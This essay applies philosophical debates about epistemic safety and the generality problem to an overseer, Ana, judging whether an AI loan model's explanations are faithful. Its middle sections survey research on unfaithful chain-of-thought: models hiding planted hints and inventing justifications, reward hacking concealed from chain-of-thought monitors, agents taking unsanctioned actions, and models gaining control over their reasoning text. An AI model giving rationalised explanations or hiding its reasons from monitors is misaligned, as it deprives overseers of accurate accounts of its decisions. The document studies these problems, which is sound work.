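Some philosophers argue that people can know things even when they could easily have been wrong. If so, premise 1 is false. Juan Comesaña gave an influential example in 2005. Andy is holding a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, so he posts Judy at a crossroads to direct the guests down the left road. He doesn't want Michael to come. If Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. One guest seriously considers dressing up as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy tells this guest that the party is down the left road, and it is. Comesaña thinks the guest knows where the party is, although he could easily have heard the same words from Judy and been wrong.

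Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh had published a similar case the year before. A man pours himself a glass of water and drinks it. The woman beside him has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have slipped a tasteless toxin into his glass, and he would still have believed he was drinking pure water. Neta and Rohrbaugh think he knows the water is pure, because she won and did nothing to it.

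Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, argues that these examples fail because the danger had passed before anyone formed a belief. He compares the partygoer to someone who hears that poisonous gas is filling the house and gets a gas mask on just in time. This person was in great danger a moment ago but can now breathe safely. Similarly, once the partygoer has decided against the costume, Judy's directions are no longer a risk to him.

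McBride's *Safety* gives a similar defence and supports it by changing the story so that the guest tosses a coin to decide whether to dress up as Michael. The guest then has no firm decision to protect him from error, and McBride finds it less natural to say that he knows where the party is. This is McBride's own judgment, not a survey result, but it suggests that the original example is persuasive partly because readers assume the guest had made up his mind.

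Bogardus, however, does not think that knowledge requires safety, and he gives an example in which the danger is still present. Smith's office has the world's most accurate clock, which keeps time with a sensitive radiation sensor. Someone has left a radioactive isotope nearby. It could decay at any moment, and when it does, it will freeze the clock at 8:22. Smith usually arrives between 8:20 and 8:25. Today she comes in at 8:22, before the isotope has decayed, and reads the correct time from a clock that is working perfectly. Bogardus thinks that she plainly knows the time, but her belief is unsafe because the clock could easily have stopped before she arrived. McBride denies that Smith knows the time.

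An overseer could be in Smith's position. Suppose every explanation from a system is faithful, but the developer has scheduled an update for a random time this morning. The update will make most explanations unfaithful without changing how they read. Ana reads an explanation at 10:04, and the update arrives at 10:05. She could easily have been wrong, but she still seems to have known that the explanation was faithful, because every explanation was faithful when she read hers. Version A is different, because most of the explanations around hers are already unfaithful.

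### Kelp's dilemma

Christoph Kelp turned examples of this kind into a more general problem, which *A new solution to the safety dilemma* (Mortini, 2022) describes in detail. A demon wants Russell to believe that it is 8:22 when he comes downstairs and looks at the grandfather clock. If Russell comes down at any other time, the demon will set the clock to 8:22. Russell happens to come down at exactly 8:22, so the demon does nothing, and Russell reads a working clock. Most people would say that he knows the time, although he would have been wrong if he had come down a minute earlier.

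Kelp compares this case with Henry's. If safety is strict enough to show that Henry lacks knowledge, it seems to show that Russell lacks it too, but if we relax it so that Russell knows, Henry seems to know as well. Anyone who thinks that Russell knows and Henry doesn't needs to explain the difference, and Kelp doubts that any version of safety can explain it.

Pritchard replies that neither man knows. On his view, Russell successfully uses his ability to read clocks but lacks knowledge because of luck in his surroundings. Faria (2020), in *Is Epistemic Safety Threatened by Frankfurt Cases?*, also defends safety against Kelp's examples. Lara Crosas (2023), in *Modalized Robust Virtue Epistemology Defended*, objects that such replies are at best incomplete because they do not explain why the two cases strike people so differently.

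Another reply is that Russell could not easily have made a mistake *by the same method*. In *Saving safety from counterexamples*, Grundmann (2018) suggests that Russell's method is reading a properly working clock, rather than just reading a clock. If the demon had interfered, Russell would have been using a different method, so that possibility doesn't make his belief unsafe.

Mortini objects that if Russell's method includes the fact that the clock works, it is hard to see why Henry's should not include the fact that he is looking at a real barn. Henry would then know too, and safety would no longer explain the case that made it attractive. Lara Crosas points out that Grundmann anticipated this objection and denied that the barn is part of Henry's method, but Crosas also raises a more direct objection. Suppose all but one of the clocks on a wall have stopped, and a man happens to look at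 the one that works. On Grundmann's view, his method is reading a working clock, so his belief is safe, although he could very easily have looked at another clock and been wrong.

Ana could give the same reply only by claiming a method that she has no way to choose over reading explanations in general. The method would be reading explanations of refusals that debt really did cause. She could say that it never leads to a mistake, but it would be odd to give her credit for it.

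Mortini's solution is to hold both the person's method and their environment fixed. Henry's environment is actually unfriendly, because the façades are there. Russell's is only potentially unfriendly, because the demon never touched the clock. If we consider only close worlds with the same environment, Henry still makes mistakes and Russell does not. Mortini also describes a driver at a fork in the road, where the right turn leads to a district full of façades. He happens to turn left into an ordinary district and sees a barn. He was lucky to end up there, but he can still know that it is a barn.

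One of Mortini's examples, taken from Jonathan Kvanvig, is very close to Ana's case. A reader picks up an accurate textbook chapter on why the Comanche people dominated the southern plains. Most of the other books within reach are full of errors, and the reader would have believed any of them. Mortini classes this as an actually unfriendly environment because the bad books are on the shelf. Ana's environment is also actually unfriendly, because the unfaithful explanations are in the files. On Mortini's version of safety, she therefore does not know that her explanation is accurate. She would know in the story about the scheduled update, and also if she had narrowly avoided a transfer to a department where most explanations were unfaithful.

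The weak point is that Mortini, as he admits, cannot say precisely where one environment ends and another begins. Henry knows that he is seeing a barn if his environment is only the spot from which he can see the real one, but not if it is the whole district. Paulson's driver, who stops at the one place where things are as they look, raises the same difficulty. Mortini suggests that we may need our judgments about knowledge to decide which environments are suitable for it, but he is not fully satisfied with this answer.

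But these examples help Ana less than they might seem to. In each case, something could have gone wrong but had not. The demon did nothing, the woman put no toxin in the water and the isotope had not yet decayed. Someone can accept that all these people have knowledge and still deny that Ana does, because things have already gone wrong in most of the files around her. To defend her knowledge, a critic would have to argue that actual fakes nearby are no worse than fakes that might have existed, which is the point long disputed in Henry's case.

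### The charge of circularity

Guindon argues in *Luck and normative achievements* that this dispute shows the case for safety is circular. Defenders of safety say that knowledge requires it because the requirement correctly predicts that Henry does not know. When asked why Henry does not know, they answer that he could easily have been wrong, which already assumes that knowledge requires safety.

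The charge does not refute safety, since a theory and the judgments it explains often support each other. Safety also has some support from other cases. Most people deny that someone knows her lottery ticket has lost before she hears the result, and safety can explain this, since a win is a close possibility in Pritchard's sense. The stopped clock and Gettier's examples give safety less support. Philosophers who think of knowledge as success through ability can explain them without safety, since the people in them do not owe their true beliefs to their abilities. These philosophers differ from defenders of safety mainly over cases like Henry's, and the surveys of people outside philosophy show little agreement about him. The circle is therefore most troubling for cases like his, which Ana's resembles.

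Guindon also argues against safety by comparing knowledge with two other achievements that cannot be a matter of luck. He argues that a person can believe something for the reasons that justify it, or do the right thing in a way that deserves moral credit, even if she could easily have failed. For example, a woman who returns a lost wallet because it belongs to someone else deserves credit, even if one more bad night's sleep would have made her keep it. Guindon thinks that at least some knowledge is an achievement of the same kind, so we should expect it to be compatible with the same luck. He accepts that this doesn't strictly follow, because knowledge might be an exception. Defenders of safety could say that it is one, since we care whether people know things partly because we want to rely on them in the future.

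Williamson acknowledges that his version is circular in a different way. He thinks we sometimes have to decide whether a person knows something before we can decide which cases count as similar. He warns that anyone who uses safety alone to work out whether a person knows will probably get it wrong. This circularity protects his version from counterexamples, so Bogardus leaves it out of his discussion. But it also makes the version useless as a premise in the argument about Ana. If we have to decide whether she knows before we can say whether the next file is a similar case, we can't use that file to show that she doesn't know. An argument from premise 1 needs a version like Pritchard's, which is open to counterexamples.

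### If safety is not necessary

Without premise 1, the argument no longer shows that Ana lacks knowledge, but the rest of it still shows that she could easily have been wrong. Her employer may care more about that than about whether her belief counts as knowledge.

A defender of the argument could also follow Mortini and replace premise 1 with the weaker claim that Ana knows only if unfaithful explanations that would fool her are not actually common in her surroundings. This claim allows for knowledge in the cases of the party, the water and both clocks. But it is still open to Guindon's charge, because it depends on the judgment that actual fakes nearby prevent knowledge.

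Another replacement avoids that problem, because Guindon and most other critics of safety who think of knowledge as an achievement already accept it. They hold that a person knows something only if she is right because of her own ability. This explains why Pat learns nothing from the hat, since she cannot tell true cards from false ones and so is not right about oranges because of any ability. It also allows that Henry knows, because his eyes respond to the barn in front of him. Ana is somewhere between the two. Like Henry's barn, the explanation she reads is genuine, since debt caused both the refusal and the sentence about it. But Henry can see the barn itself, whereas Ana cannot see the model's reasons. She has only the text, which would have been the same if the postcode had caused the refusal.

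## How often AI explanations are unfaithful

Premise 2 of the argument about Ana is that unfaithful explanations are common among those she could easily have been given. Measuring how common they are for a real system is hard because nobody has a full record of the model's reasons to compare with its text. Researchers instead create situations in which they know part of what caused an answer, or in which a model that reasoned the way its explanation says would have to answer consistently. Their results range from 0.04% of cases to nearly all of them, largely because the studies count different things.

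*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The model may write a justification for an answer it had already reached (post-hoc rationalisation). It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, even though the words don't reflect that computation. Or the text may carry information in its choice or order of words that an ordinary reader would miss (steganography). No single test catches all three. If a model refuses an application because of the postcode but its explanation cites debt, post-hoc rationalisation is the first thing to suspect.

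### Planting a hint

Most claims of unfaithfulness rest on a test that uses a planted hint. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint for an option the model did not choose, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it. The researcher then counts the new chain of thought as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. The researcher leaves out questions on which the model doesn't switch to the hinted answer.

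Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could rationalise answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before replying. When the models used a hint, they revealed it in only 1–20% of cases, according to the summary in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026).

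Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reproduced this pattern before criticising the test. They gave three small open models questions that require several steps of reasoning, along with one of three hints: the professor's opinion, a metadata tag containing the answer, or black squares marking it. For every combination of model and hint, when the hint changed the model's answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention it. For the metadata and the squares, nearly all omitted it. The rate was somewhat lower for two larger models on one set of questions, where it fell as low as 65%.

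With this design, the researcher knows one real cause of the answer because she planted it. But the results are a poor guide to how often chains of thought are unfaithful overall. The test counts only cases in which a hint changed the answer, so every chain of thought it counts had an influence to leave out. A rate of 80% means that the chain of thought omitted the hint in 80% of those cases, not that 80% of all chains of thought are unfaithful. The test also can't detect influences that nobody planted.

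Zaman and Srivastava used another language model to judge whether each text mentions the hint. Its labels matched their own 80% of the time, but most texts don't mention the hint, so a judge can score well by nearly always answering no. Only 36% of the texts it classed as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the texts that mention it. If these figures hold throughout the data, the false positives and misses almost cancel out, so the overall rate would be about right even though the label on any one text is unreliable.

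### Editing the reasoning

Another kind of test changes the chain of thought but not the question. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it and rewording it. If a model gives the same answer after someone deletes half of its reasoning, it probably didn't need that half. Lanham and colleagues found that models could still reach the correct answer when the reasoning stopped early or contained errors.

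Davies and Bearman explain which fault each edit can detect. If the words express the model's computation, corrupting them should make its answers worse, so unchanged answers suggest that the model didn't use what the text said. Rewording the text should make no difference, so worse answers after rewording suggest that the exact words carried hidden information. Some parts of the text can also affect the answer more than others. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* mentions a study in which the written steps stopped affecting the answer 70–85% of the way through the chain.

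Zaman and Srivastava applied two tests of this kind to the texts that had failed their hint test. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and counted the original as faithful if the answer changed. More than 20% of the texts passed in many settings, and 60% passed for one model with the black squares. In the other, they adjusted the model's parameters so that it unlearned a single written step, and counted the whole text as faithful if unlearning any one step changed the answer. For the same model, at least half of the texts they could test this way passed.

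A text can therefore pass an editing test because it affects the answer, yet fail the hint test because it doesn't mention one particular influence, which may be the one that mattered most. The unlearning test is also easy to pass, since one effective step is enough for a whole chain to pass.

Editing tests can also err in the other direction. A model that can do a sum without writing anything down might still write out the steps it used. If a researcher deletes those steps, the model will give the same answer, and the test will class an accurate explanation as unfaithful.

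### Asking the same thing twice

Planted hints and edited texts are both artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithfulness in responses to plainly worded questions with nothing added. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which the second reverses the first, such as "Did film A come out later than film B?" and "Did film B come out later than film A?" The right answer is yes to one and no to the other. They asked each of 15 models every question ten times.

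One pair of questions put to Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 198 times and to the second 126 times. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who read only that one.

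Arcuschin and colleagues classed a pair as unfaithful if it met three criteria. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. And the question it did worse on had to be the one whose correct answer went against that leaning. The results for some of the models were:

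| Model | Pairs classed as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure represents two pairs. It is low partly because the model often declined to answer. With a small thinking budget, it gave at least one "unknown" response to 27.1% of the questions. With the largest budget, this fell to 6.5%, and the share of unfaithful pairs rose slightly because the model invented reasons for answering some questions it had previously declined.

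A model can also give inconsistent answers because a question is ambiguous. Rates in earlier versions of the study ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% and fell when Arcuschin and colleagues removed more of the ambiguous pairs. They estimate that about 2% ambiguity remains, which could matter for a model with a rate of 1% or 2% but not for GPT-4o-mini.

Another possible explanation is that rewording a question changes which facts a model recalls, so its text might accurately report reasoning from different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this explains everything. In a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts both times but argued differently. The leaning towards yes or no was also partly detectable in the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. But in a median of 52% of the pairs, only the facts changed. The researchers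 think the model was selecting facts to fit an answer, since it tended to be right in one version and wrong in the reverse, but the evidence is weaker for these pairs.

Even if every flagged pair is a true case, these rates are not the share of unfaithful explanations, because the test can detect a bias only where it leads to a wrong answer. A model that leans towards "no" will also answer "no" when that is correct. The reasons it gives may be just as unrelated to the cause, but its answers would not show this. The test would therefore miss many files like Ana's, where the applicants' debts could make each refusal look correct.

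Arcuschin and colleagues found a different fault in six models' solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. They checked only solutions with the correct final answer, and some of these contained plainly illogical steps that the model presented as sound. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, found that it did not work, and wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. When the researchers later generated new solutions to problems where they had confirmed such shortcuts, 65% of the new solutions contained them, compared with 18.8% of solutions in general. Reasoning models took fewer shortcuts than the other models.

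Whether such a solution is unfaithful depends on what we take it to report. If the model really did generalize from one failed example, the text shows that step accurately, and the step is just bad reasoning. Only the claim of a careful examination is false. An overseer could catch this by checking the logic, without knowing anything about the model, but she could not do the same with Ana's refusals.

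### Looking inside the model

All these methods infer a model's reasoning from what it writes and answers. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* notes Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works internally. Tracing the model's internal activity answers this objection most directly. Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that the process did not match the model's description of carrying digits. But one sum can't show how often explanations are unfaithful. The model also gave its description afterward, when asked about its method, so the mismatch isn't evidence about reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

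Zaman and Srivastava searched their models' internal activity for traces of the professor hint in cases where the text never mentioned it. They used the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into the words the model most favours at that point. Words from the hint appeared near the word "answer", after transitions such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. The hint was therefore still present in the model's processing while the model wrote text that did not refer to the hint.

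Finding a trace does not prove that it affected the answer, so they also measured how the hint's influence reached the answer. Let x be the question and c the reasoning that the model writes for it, let x_h be the question with the hint and c_h the reasoning that the model writes for that, and let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. They calculated two averages over many questions:

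- Direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
- Indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

To measure the hint's direct effect on the answer, researchers add the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote with it. If that reasoning were only a rationalisation, swapping it in should not change the answer, and the indirect effect should be about zero.

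With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, and in some cases it was larger than the direct effect. With the metadata hint, which reveals the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. So a hint can change the answer partly through a chain of thought that never mentions it.

This result complicates Ana's case. Suppose the postcode leads her model to write that the debts are too high, and this sentence then causes the model to refuse. The sentence would be a real cause of the refusal, and it would pass an editing test. But Ana would still be wrong to conclude that the applicant was refused for debt rather than postcode, because the model would have judged the same debts differently at another address. The religion example in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, where the model judged the same debt ratio in two different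 ways, may work like this.

### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. Any short explanation has to leave out many things, and if the hint is merely one of them, what the explanation does say may still be accurate.

They tested this by generating 128 responses to each question and estimating how often a batch of a given size would include at least one that mentioned the hint. If a model leaves out the hint only because a short text must be selective, some of its other attempts at the same question should mention it. With the professor hint, one model's estimated rate was close to 90% for batches of 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. For the metadata and black-square hints, larger batches made little difference.

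Repeated sampling alone could account for the 90%. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, a batch of 16 would contain at least one mention about 89% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the objection that they are picking out the few faithful responses, and reply that chance would have produced similar growth for all three hints. But the results for the metadata and the squares would also stay flat if each response had almost no chance of mentioning those hints. In any case, an overseer normally reads one explanation, and it doesn't help her that the model might have mentioned the postcode in one of 15 others.

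Their criticism of the hint test is still partly right. Suppose the professor's opinion makes a model reconsider option B, and the model then finds a good argument for B and gives it. Leaving out the professor would be a small omission. It would be a serious one if the model chose B only because of the professor and would have found an argument for any option. Both explanations get the same score on the hint test. How much the omission matters to an overseer depends on what she infers from the explanation. Ana infers that debt, rather than something else, explains the refusal, so an explanation that leaves out a decisive postcode misleads her whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete. It also fails Barez and colleagues' requirement that a faithful report include every factor that causally affected the decision.

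Some researchers think that whether a chain of thought should be called "unfaithful" matters less than what a reader can learn from it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 post titled *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*, by Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The evidence for that claim is good when the reader is a monitor looking for misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that can read the chain of thought do better than monitors that see only a model's actions, and that longer chains are usually easier to monitor. Davies and Bearman add a case from 2026, in which OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions involving the company Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught this if it had been running.

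A monitor can succeed by finding a sign of trouble anywhere in a long record, so it doesn't need any particular text to be faithful, but Ana needs this text to be right about this refusal. Faithfulness also depends on how hard the task is. If a model can't do a task without writing out the steps, much of the work has to appear in the text. A model can probably refuse a loan without writing anything, so the text it does write can more easily misreport the cause.

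Arcuschin and colleagues similarly think that chains of thought are more useful for spotting flawed reasoning, and so for discounting an output, than for certifying that an output is correct. An overseer learns much more from finding a bad reason in the text than from finding none.

### Current models

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by October 2026 and found that none of them reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, which makes the newer evidence harder to compare. Anthropic's automated audits include a score for unfaithful thinking, and they still find some in every model, though less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggests that the model's chain of thought is less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Google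 DeepMind does not systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports.

Researchers outside these companies have tested open models, which anyone can download. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites Young's 2026 evaluation of 12 such models, which found that 39.7% to 89.9% of their reasoning was faithful, depending on the model. A model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. The paper also cites another 2026 study, which found that training a model only to get correct answers made its reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful without making its answers less accurate.

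Developers publish more about monitorability, which is how well someone can detect particular things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two abilities that could weaken it. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning, which improves as a model gets better at predicting text in its initial training and with some changes to its architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link with text prediction. The second is controlling what the chain of thought contains, which can improve with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that together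 they suggest models become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

Davies and Bearman compare the three companies' latest results and point out that a model that can control its chain of thought does not necessarily use that control to hide something. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had substantially more control over its reasoning text than its predecessors. Anthropic found slightly more in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier version, and Google DeepMind found no more in Gemini 4 Argon than in Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for the length of the text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

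One recent result comes closer to a rate of unfaithfulness. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Google DeepMind analysed a small training run, not used for any released model, in which the training process could reward or penalise the chain of thought. At the start, the model did not mention the hack in 11.2% of the cases in which it hacked. By the end, this had risen to 36.4%, and signs of hacking in its solutions had become more common. In a similar run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

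Training an AI's explanations to please readers or graders may stop it from mentioning a bad reason without stopping it from acting on that reason. The explanations would then look better while becoming less faithful. How often this happens in released products is unknown.

### The share in ordinary use

The high rates from hint tests and the low rates from paired questions are compatible, because hint tests include only answers that a hidden influence decided. Let h be the share of a system's decisions that some such influence settles, and let m be the share of *those* decisions in which the explanation mentions it. Then the share of all explanations that leave out a deciding influence is

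h × (1 − m).

Hint tests give low estimates of m, at least for planted hints. They can't be used to estimate h in ordinary use, because they are designed so that h is 100%. If m is 10%, the share of all explanations that leave out a deciding influence is 4.5% when hidden influences settle 5% of decisions, and 54% when they settle 60%. At that value of m, h would have to be above about 56% for most explanations to leave out a deciding influence, as in Ana's story.

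The loan experiment in *Biases in the Blind Spot* gives some idea of h for a single attribute. The applicant's religion shifted the approval rate by 3.7 points. It may have changed more decisions than that, since changes in opposite directions cancel out, but a shift of this size is no reason to think it changed most of them. Several hidden attributes together could change more decisions, and a particular lender's model could be far worse. To find out, someone would have to change the attributes in that lender's own applications.

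Even a good estimate of h × (1 − m) would leave out texts that serve only as scaffolding and explanations that mention the deciding influence but are wrong about the rest. Almost all of the figures concern chains of thought, so we can learn little from them about heat-maps or explanations that a model gives afterwards. The questions in these experiments also mostly have definite right answers. Arcuschin and colleagues note that unfaithfulness is harder to detect where several arguments could be valid, as is often the case in lending. They also note that their prompts, though natural, did not come from real users.

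The share of unfaithful explanations could also be higher among those that overseers read than among all those that the model writes. If a system generates many candidate answers and passes on the one that looks best, it may favour polished answers over accurate ones. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that the selected answer could then be the most misleading of the candidates.

Some studies that seem relevant don't measure faithfulness. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), for example, tested whether language models' explanations describe the world correctly, by comparing them with what actually happened when the models tuned software. In one area the models' actions succeeded more often than their explanations were correct, and in another the reverse was true.

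No one can therefore give a single figure for how often AI explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use. *Lie to Me* notes that a model's faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured. On plain factual questions, the best models in Arcuschin and colleagues' experiment rarely contradicted themselves in a way that exposed their reasoning as unfaithful. When something the model doesn't normally write about decides its answer, the explanation usually leaves it out. So Premise 2 is well supported if the explanations Ana could easily have seen are those for refusals that the postcode decided, but much less so if they include everything the model writes.

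## Which explanations count as nearby, and whether the model is part of the method

Whether premise 2 is true depends on which explanations Ana could easily have met. Suppose the bank's model wrote 10,000 explanations last year, for approvals as well as refusals, and 7,000 of them were faithful. In 2,000 of them, the model gave debt as its reason for refusing a loan, and only 600 of these were faithful. In 100 of the debt refusals, the applicant owed so much that the model would have refused the loan at almost any address, and 98 of those 100 explanations were faithful.

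Ana's explanation belongs to all of these groups, so she is reading a text from a source that is right 70%, 30% or 98% of the time, depending on which group we choose. We could also choose a narrower group, such as every text the model might write for this application with this prompt. These texts can differ because language models choose their words partly at random. The narrowest group contains only the text in front of her, and it is 100% faithful. All of these figures are correct, because an explanation has a rate only as a member of a group, which statisticians call its reference class.

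### The generality problem

The same difficulty affects reliabilism, the family of views on which whether a belief is justified, or counts as knowledge, depends on how reliably the process that produced it leads to the truth. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe a woman named Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one near her house. She is plainly justified. But the events in her eyes and brain that led to this belief happened only once, and only a repeatable type of process can be right most of the time. These events belong to many types, such as seeing, identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid barrier, since there is glass in the window. Some of these types are very reliable and others are very unreliable. Until reliabilists say which type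 counts, their theory doesn't settle whether Smith's belief is justified.

Conee and Feldman require a solution to follow a general principle. Without one, anyone can pick a convenient type after deciding whether a belief is justified, which is like claiming to know what wins horse races and naming only "the suitable type of horse". The types must also fit our judgments about which beliefs are justified, and the principle must not rely on a notion of good evidence that has nothing to do with reliability. Everyday categories are too broad, since a quick glance can justify Smith in believing that there is a tree in the garden but not that it has a particular number of leaves. Conee and Feldman find no better answer in scientific categories or conversational context, and call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

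Safety faces the same problem as reliabilism. Wallbridge (2016), in *Solving the Current Generality Problem*, points out that whether someone could easily have been wrong *in the same way* depends on what counts as the same way. If that way covers everything Henry believes by sight among the façades, his mistakes about barns will count against his belief that a warning light on his dashboard is flashing. If it covers only the one belief he formed, the way is reliable whenever that belief is true.

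### Two proposed solutions

Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that the relevant type is believing this particular proposition on this particular evidence. For Ana, that means using the model's text and the figures in the file as evidence that debt caused the refusal. The proposal is attractive because other theories of justification also need an account of which evidence a belief rests on. But it doesn't settle how detailed the description of the evidence should be. If Ana's evidence includes the size of this applicant's debts, the type covers only refusals with debts that large and is 98% reliable. If her evidence is just that the figures match the text, the type is 30% reliable.

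Wallbridge objects to the detailed description with another story about Henry. Henry now knows the district is full of façades, but he doesn't know that all the façades are green and all the real barns are red. He sees a red barn and believes there is a red barn in the field. Beliefs of exactly this kind are always true there, so on Comesaña's proposal Henry's belief comes from a reliable process. Wallbridge thinks it clearly isn't justified, because Henry was convinced by the barn-like look and would have been convinced by a green façade too. Ana is in a similar position if the refusals with large debts happen to be the ones with accurate explanations. She doesn't know this, and she would have believed the same text about a smaller debt.

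Wallbridge's own solution matches each part of the evidence with the part of the belief it supports, and requires every one of these links to be reliable. Henry's belief fails because he takes anything that looks like a barn to be a barn. In Ana's case, the file shows how large the debts were, but only the model's text indicates that they caused the refusal. Her trust in that text therefore has to be reliable by itself, which rules out the 98% figure. The solution doesn't settle which of the other two figures applies, because she might be trusting just what the model writes about debt or everything it writes.

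James Beebe's 2004 proposal is statistical. As Dutant and Olsson (2013) explain in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, Beebe starts with processes that solve the same kind of problem by the same procedure in minds of the same basic design. He then divides them by every further condition that changes the chance of a true belief. A condition C makes a difference within a type T if

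P(true belief | T and C) ≠ P(true belief | T).

The relevant type is the broadest group that contains the belief and within which no further condition affects accuracy. The accuracy of judgments by sight, for example, depends on the lighting but not on the day of the week.

Dutant and Olsson prove that this procedure cannot work as it stands. In any group that contains both true and false beliefs, being true is itself a condition that makes a difference, because it raises the chance of truth to 1. The procedure can therefore stop dividing only at groups in which the chance of truth is 1 or 0. Among the 100 refusals with very large debts, the procedure would separate the 98 accurate explanations from the other two. Ana's method would then be perfectly reliable because she is right, and would have been perfectly unreliable if she had been wrong. They also show that the same happens if we count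 only large changes in the chance of truth, or only changes that cross some threshold for reliability.

Dutant and Olsson argue that it isn't enough to exclude conditions that we can identify only by looking at the outcome. They describe a version of Smith who takes any tree with biggish leaves for a maple. She is right much more often when there are maples nearby, and someone could find out where the maples are without checking any of her beliefs. But being near maples doesn't make her careless procedure a good one.

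### Which rate applies to Ana

In both the red barn and careless Smith cases, the person ignores a lucky feature of the situation when making a judgment. Good light is different because most people withhold judgment when it is too dark to see properly. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Epistemic Dependence and Cognitive Ability*, calls this a precautionary ability and compares it to a sniper's ability to refrain from shooting in a strong wind. This suggests a test for choosing a reference class, though it doesn't fully solve the generality problem. A feature should narrow the class only if the person relies on it or withholds judgment when it is missing.

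By this test, the 98% figure does not apply to Ana in version A, because she would have accepted the explanation whatever the size of the debts, as long as its figures matched the file. The 98% figure would apply if she accepted explanations about debt only when the debts were above a certain level.

The 70% figure includes explanations of approvals, which Ana doesn't review, and the model may not be equally dependable on approvals and refusals. In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker mentions a mechanic who tells her only truths about her car but is wildly wrong about driving directions. It would be odd to count his bad directions against what he says about the engine, or to count the model's accurate explanations of approvals in favour of its explanations of refusals. So 30% is the best figure for Ana.

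Someone deciding whether to buy the model may have good reason to use the 70%, and a lawyer asking about this applicant's refusal may have good reason to use the 98%. Mark Heller has argued that the generality problem has no fixed answer, because the correct type varies with the context. This is plausible for the buyer and the lawyer, who are asking different questions. But premise 2 is about how Ana's way of reading could have led her wrong, and this restricts the choice of type much more than Heller's view suggests.

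### Common is not the same as close

Whether something could easily have happened depends on how little would have had to change for it to happen, not on how often it happens. In Fricker's example, someone reaches the opera just as the doors are closing. She might easily have missed the first act, even if she has never missed one before. Fricker notes that a process can likewise be unreliable in a particular situation despite a good record, or reliable despite a bad one.

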